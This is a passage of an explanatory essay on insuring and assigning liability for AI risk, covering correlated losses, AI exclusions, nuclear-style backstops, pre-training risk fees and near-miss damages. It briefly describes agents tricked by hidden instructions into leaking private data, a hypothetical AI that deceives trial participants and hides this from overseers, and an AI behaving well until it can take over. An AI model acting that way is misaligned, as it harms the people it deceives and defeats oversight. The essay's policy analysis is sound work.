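Past claims can be misleading too. The median heavy-tailed claim is 0.41, compared with 0.69 for exponential claims, so the more dangerous business usually looks cheaper at first. Even after 500 heavy-tailed claims, there is about a 59 percent chance that none has exceeded 30.

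Insurers protect themselves by capping how much each policy pays. With a fixed cap, Lundberg's limit applies again. But the cap doesn't make the disaster any smaller, and someone else has to bear any loss above it.

### What makes a risk insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the classic tests of insurability to six. Losses should be random, measurable, independent of one another and limited in size. Customers should be able to afford a premium that covers the insurer's costs, and they shouldn't cause the losses on purpose.

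Independence between claims makes a large number of customers useful to an insurer. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim this year. It should expect about 100 claims. If the claims are independent and the insurer has enough money each year to pay 140 claims, it will run out less than once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and a tenth of each customer's risk comes from a fault that would hit everyone at once. The insurer still expects 100 claims a year, but there is a 0.1 percent chance of 10,000 claims in a single year. It would need about 70 times as much money to survive that year, and adding customers who use the same model would only increase the loss.

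Even a weak connection between customers can undo most of the benefit of having many. If the losses of any two customers have correlation *ρ*, then *n* customers spread the risk only as well as

1/(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 customers are worth about 99.

Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few large AI models as the clearest new problem for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers might absorb one company's very large AI loss, but can't easily price an AI provider's mistake that causes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many customers.

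Some AI failures aren't random enough to insure, because the AI's design makes it easy for attackers to cause them. If an agent can read private data, receive material from strangers and send messages, attackers can hide instructions in that material to make the agent send them the data. Leung and colleagues think companies should fix the design of such agents before they look for insurance.

### Pooling, and who insures the largest pool

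Pooling is especially useful against losses that take most of a person's wealth, because each loss also reduces what they can earn later. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (Wand, Kamps and Skjold, 2024) describes a model in which people judge insurance by how fast their wealth grows over time. In one version, a person has a 5 percent chance of losing 95 percent of their wealth, so the average loss for someone with $100,000 is $4,750.

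Under the growth rule, that person would pay up to about $13,900 to get rid of the risk. An insurer with $1 million would accept it for about $5,000, because the same loss would take less than a tenth of its wealth. Any premium in between leaves both better off. Standard economics reaches a similar result by assuming that people dislike risk.

The deal depends on the insurer being large enough. An insurer with only $50,000 couldn't pay a $95,000 claim, whatever premium the customer offered. Wand and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which some members of the group grow rich by insuring the others. If one of these insurers grows too large, nobody else can take on its risks, and its growth slows until it has no advantage left.

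Families buy cover from insurers, and insurers buy it from larger companies called reinsurers. When a disaster is too big for reinsurers, governments step in, and a country that can't cope may get loans and food from abroad. Each step relies on somebody outside the disaster who still has something to give. Humanity as a whole can't get this kind of help, because there is nobody outside it to provide it.

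### Which AI losses insurers will cover

Many business policies date from before companies used AI widely and don't address it, so insurers could end up paying for AI failures they never priced. They had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, Lloyd's of London began to require clear wording on whether property reinsurance covered cyber losses.

Many insurers have chosen to exclude AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced exclusions for generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in August that more insurers were preparing to follow. According to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies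 by November, and most affected businesses hadn't checked their cover.

Other insurers are selling cover for AI risks. Munich Re has covered losses from declining model performance since 2018, and two specialists in AI liability, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers accept some types of AI risk and reject others. Their study relied on insurers' public statements, and the contracts may pay out less than advertised.

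The largest AI developers are hard to insure. EconoFact, an economics website, cites a 2025 report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits, and says that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. That was a large but ordinary loss. Anthropic warned investors that for a catastrophic AI incident, there might not be enough capacity in any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

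*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the US government to help build a stronger market for AI insurance, because businesses may hesitate to use AI that they can't insure. This worry is reasonable for ordinary failures. But if the missing cover is for catastrophes, sensibly priced insurance might have caused some of that hesitation anyway.

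### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes its three layers of protection. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers anything larger. If an accident did $20 billion of damage, the government would have to cover about $6.5 billion.

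*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar structure for AI catastrophes. In return for its promise, the government could demand better security, more openness or a share of the premiums. According to the paper, the nuclear scheme gave private insurers the confidence to enter the market and has earned the government a little money. But no American accident has yet reached the second layer, so the scheme's finances are another clean record that provides little evidence about the worst case.

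In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Weil (2024) argues that Price-Anderson is a bad precedent for AI. The act limits nuclear companies' liability, which is tolerable because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe. Weil therefore wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe, so that they have a reason to look for better safety methods.

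Cristian Trout, who has written several papers on AI insurance, is more sympathetic to the nuclear model. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he recommends clear liability and compulsory insurance for AI, partly because insurers have a reason to study the risks and encourage safer designs. But he criticizes how the government priced its nuclear guarantee. It charged plants a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output, so operators who ran their plants more carefully paid no less.

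### Charging for risks that nobody can insure

A company has little financial reason to worry about damage it could never pay for. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most what it has, so its expected loss is $500 million.

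Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that anyone who trains a model above a certain size pay the government a fee, based on the estimated risk, before any harm occurs. If a training run had a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion, and a developer that halved the risk would save $5 billion.

The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that were more common than participants predicted. If they expected 20 percent to choose "high risk" and 40 percent did, that answer would score well. In theory, people who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too. Since developers would still want lower fees, the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's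 fee.

Trout would spend the money on safety research, with larger public contributions for projects that more developers support. Under the formula he suggests, the government adds up the square roots of the developers' contributions, squares the result, and raises the project's funding to that amount. If ten developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $90 million, for a total of $100 million. If one developer gave the whole $10 million, the government would add nothing.

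The survey at best reveals what experts believe, so if they all underestimate the danger, the fee will be too low even when everyone is honest. Trout also acknowledges that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks, meaning they could not pay for the damage. The fee could still discourage developers from taking such a risk, but the promise to pay would be worthless.

Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else pays when things go wrong. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than this carelessness causes. He expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt bystanders. Companies already have a reason to protect their customers, who can stop buying a product that injures them, but bystanders have no such power.

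Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance only for catastrophic risks. He would prefer that the few leading AI developers be covered by a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up an insurer just for itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but the company didn't fund the paper.

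A mutual would spread risk poorly if it had only a handful of members and they all built similar systems, since their failures could easily be connected. Its value would have to come from inspecting its members and refusing to cover reckless ones. That might work, because each member would have to help pay for the others' disasters.

### Damages for near misses

Weil instead proposes making developers pay after a smaller failure that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough willing participants, it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 people, who each lose $100,000.

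Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But suppose a jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while still in business and able to pay.

American courts usually reserve such punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and are reluctant to set them at many times the ordinary damages. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change this. Trout objects that juries' estimates would vary wildly, and that companies might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least sees how a system failed.

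The damages would depend heavily on that estimate. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, a jury that valued the catastrophe at $1 trillion would award an extra $1 billion if it put the chance of ruin at one in 1,000, but only $1 million if it put the chance at one in a million. A developer might redesign its tests to avoid paying $1 billion, but it would have little reason to do so to avoid paying $1 million.

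Weil's plan also depends on near misses. If only one dangerous system in ten causes a smaller disaster first, developers will on average pay for only a tenth of the risk, unless courts multiply the damages by ten. If an AI system behaved well until it could take over, there would be no earlier harm to sue over. Weil accepts that his approach works badly if near misses are rare, though he doubts that they are. He would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models became more dangerous. He was still presenting this proposal in a February 2026 talk (Harvard College, 2026).

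### Estimating losses that have never happened

Trout's fees, Weil's damages and any insurer's premiums all require someone to estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. Insurers already do this for terrorism. The US Treasury once asked them how much they would have to pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers if a car bomb scattered radioactive cesium over Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind.

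In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest doing the same for advanced AI. One group writes a detailed story about a possible catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often it might happen and what it would cost. An agency adds the result to its running estimate of the total risk, publishes the story and the numbers, and asks for another story.

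The expected yearly loss from each kind of catastrophe is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. Suppose AI accidents of the kind that have already happened cost $1 billion a year. Suppose also that a $500 billion disaster happens once in 200 years and a $5 trillion disaster once in 1,000 years. These disasters add $2.5 billion and $5 billion to the expected yearly loss, bringing it to $8.5 billion. An analyst who counted the past accidents but only a fifth of the expected loss from the two disasters would estimate $2.5 billion a year.

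Separating the two groups should keep a vivid story from seeming more likely than it is. The underwriters haven't spent weeks inventing the disaster, so they can more easily conclude that it will almost never happen. A detailed story can also show where somebody could have stopped the disaster, which may be more useful than the estimate.

The method can't include disasters that nobody imagines, and nobody can check its estimates against events that haven't happened. The basic model also treats catastrophes as independent, although one attack may encourage others and a power failure can bring down banks. Carpenter and colleagues accept these limits. They also suggest keeping some of the stories private, because a misaligned AI might read the published ones and choose something else.

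### When the average loss is infinite

The calculations in *Dark Speculation* assume that each kind of catastrophe has a finite average cost. The economist Martin Weitzman questioned that kind of assumption in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). According to his "dismal theorem", under two conditions there is no limit to how much people today should give up so that people in the future can have slightly more.

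One condition is that the chance of extremely bad outcomes falls too slowly as the outcomes get worse. Weitzman thought this was likely when people have little experience to learn from. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, people who have to estimate its width should assign extreme outcomes a higher probability than they would if they knew it. The other condition is that the value of a little extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

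An example shows how the conditions work together. Let *c* be future consumption as a share of today's, somewhere between 0 and 1, and suppose that a little extra consumption then is worth 1/*c*³ times as much as it is today. If the chance of ending up below *c* is *c*⁴, there is a one in 100 million chance of falling below 1 percent of today's level, and extra future consumption is worth an average of four times as much as it is today. If the chance is *c*² instead, the risk of falling below 1 percent is still only one in 10,000, but the average value of extra future consumption is infinite.

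William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that these conditions are too special for the theorem to cover most risks. With a thinner tail, the average is finite and ordinary economic analysis works. Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that consumption becomes infinitely valuable as it approaches zero. A society that believed this would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of destitution, and no society behaves that way. Taleb and colleagues face much the same objection when they treat ruin as an infinite harm.

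Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally, and he agreed that it disappears if there is a limit to how bad things can get. But the answer then depends heavily on the limit. In the *c*² example, the average value is about 300 if consumption can't fall below 1 percent of today's level, and about 30,000 if it can't fall below 0.01 percent. People can't learn from normal life which limit to use.

Nordhaus seems right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending, and Weitzman seems right that the worst outcomes can dominate a calculation even when nobody can measure them. He also recognized that extreme outcomes would matter less if people could discover the danger and change course in time. He doubted that they could with climate change, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. For AI, the equivalent question is whether people could notice a failure and stop it before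 losing the power to do so.

### The price of insuring against extinction

Suppose a company sold insurance against human extinction. It would never have to pay a claim, so it could profit at any premium, and competition would push the price toward zero whether the yearly chance of extinction was one in ten or one in a billion. The price would therefore contain no information about the risk.

A disaster that people survive can distort the price in a similar way. If an insurer with $100 billion covers a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion loss, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the insurer would pay only $1 billion on average, because it can't pay out more than the $100 billion it has before going bankrupt. A premium only slightly above $1 billion would therefore look profitable.

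Insurance works much better for AI failures that are limited in size and mostly independent of each other. If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong doses, an insurer can compensate the patients, charge the hospital more and insist on better checks before renewing the policy. The premium gives careless users a reason to improve, and the insurer learns from every claim.

Nobody would be alive to receive compensation after extinction, so payments can only deter developers from risking it. Fees before training and damages after near misses might persuade a developer to take less risk, but someone other than the market has to decide how large they should be.
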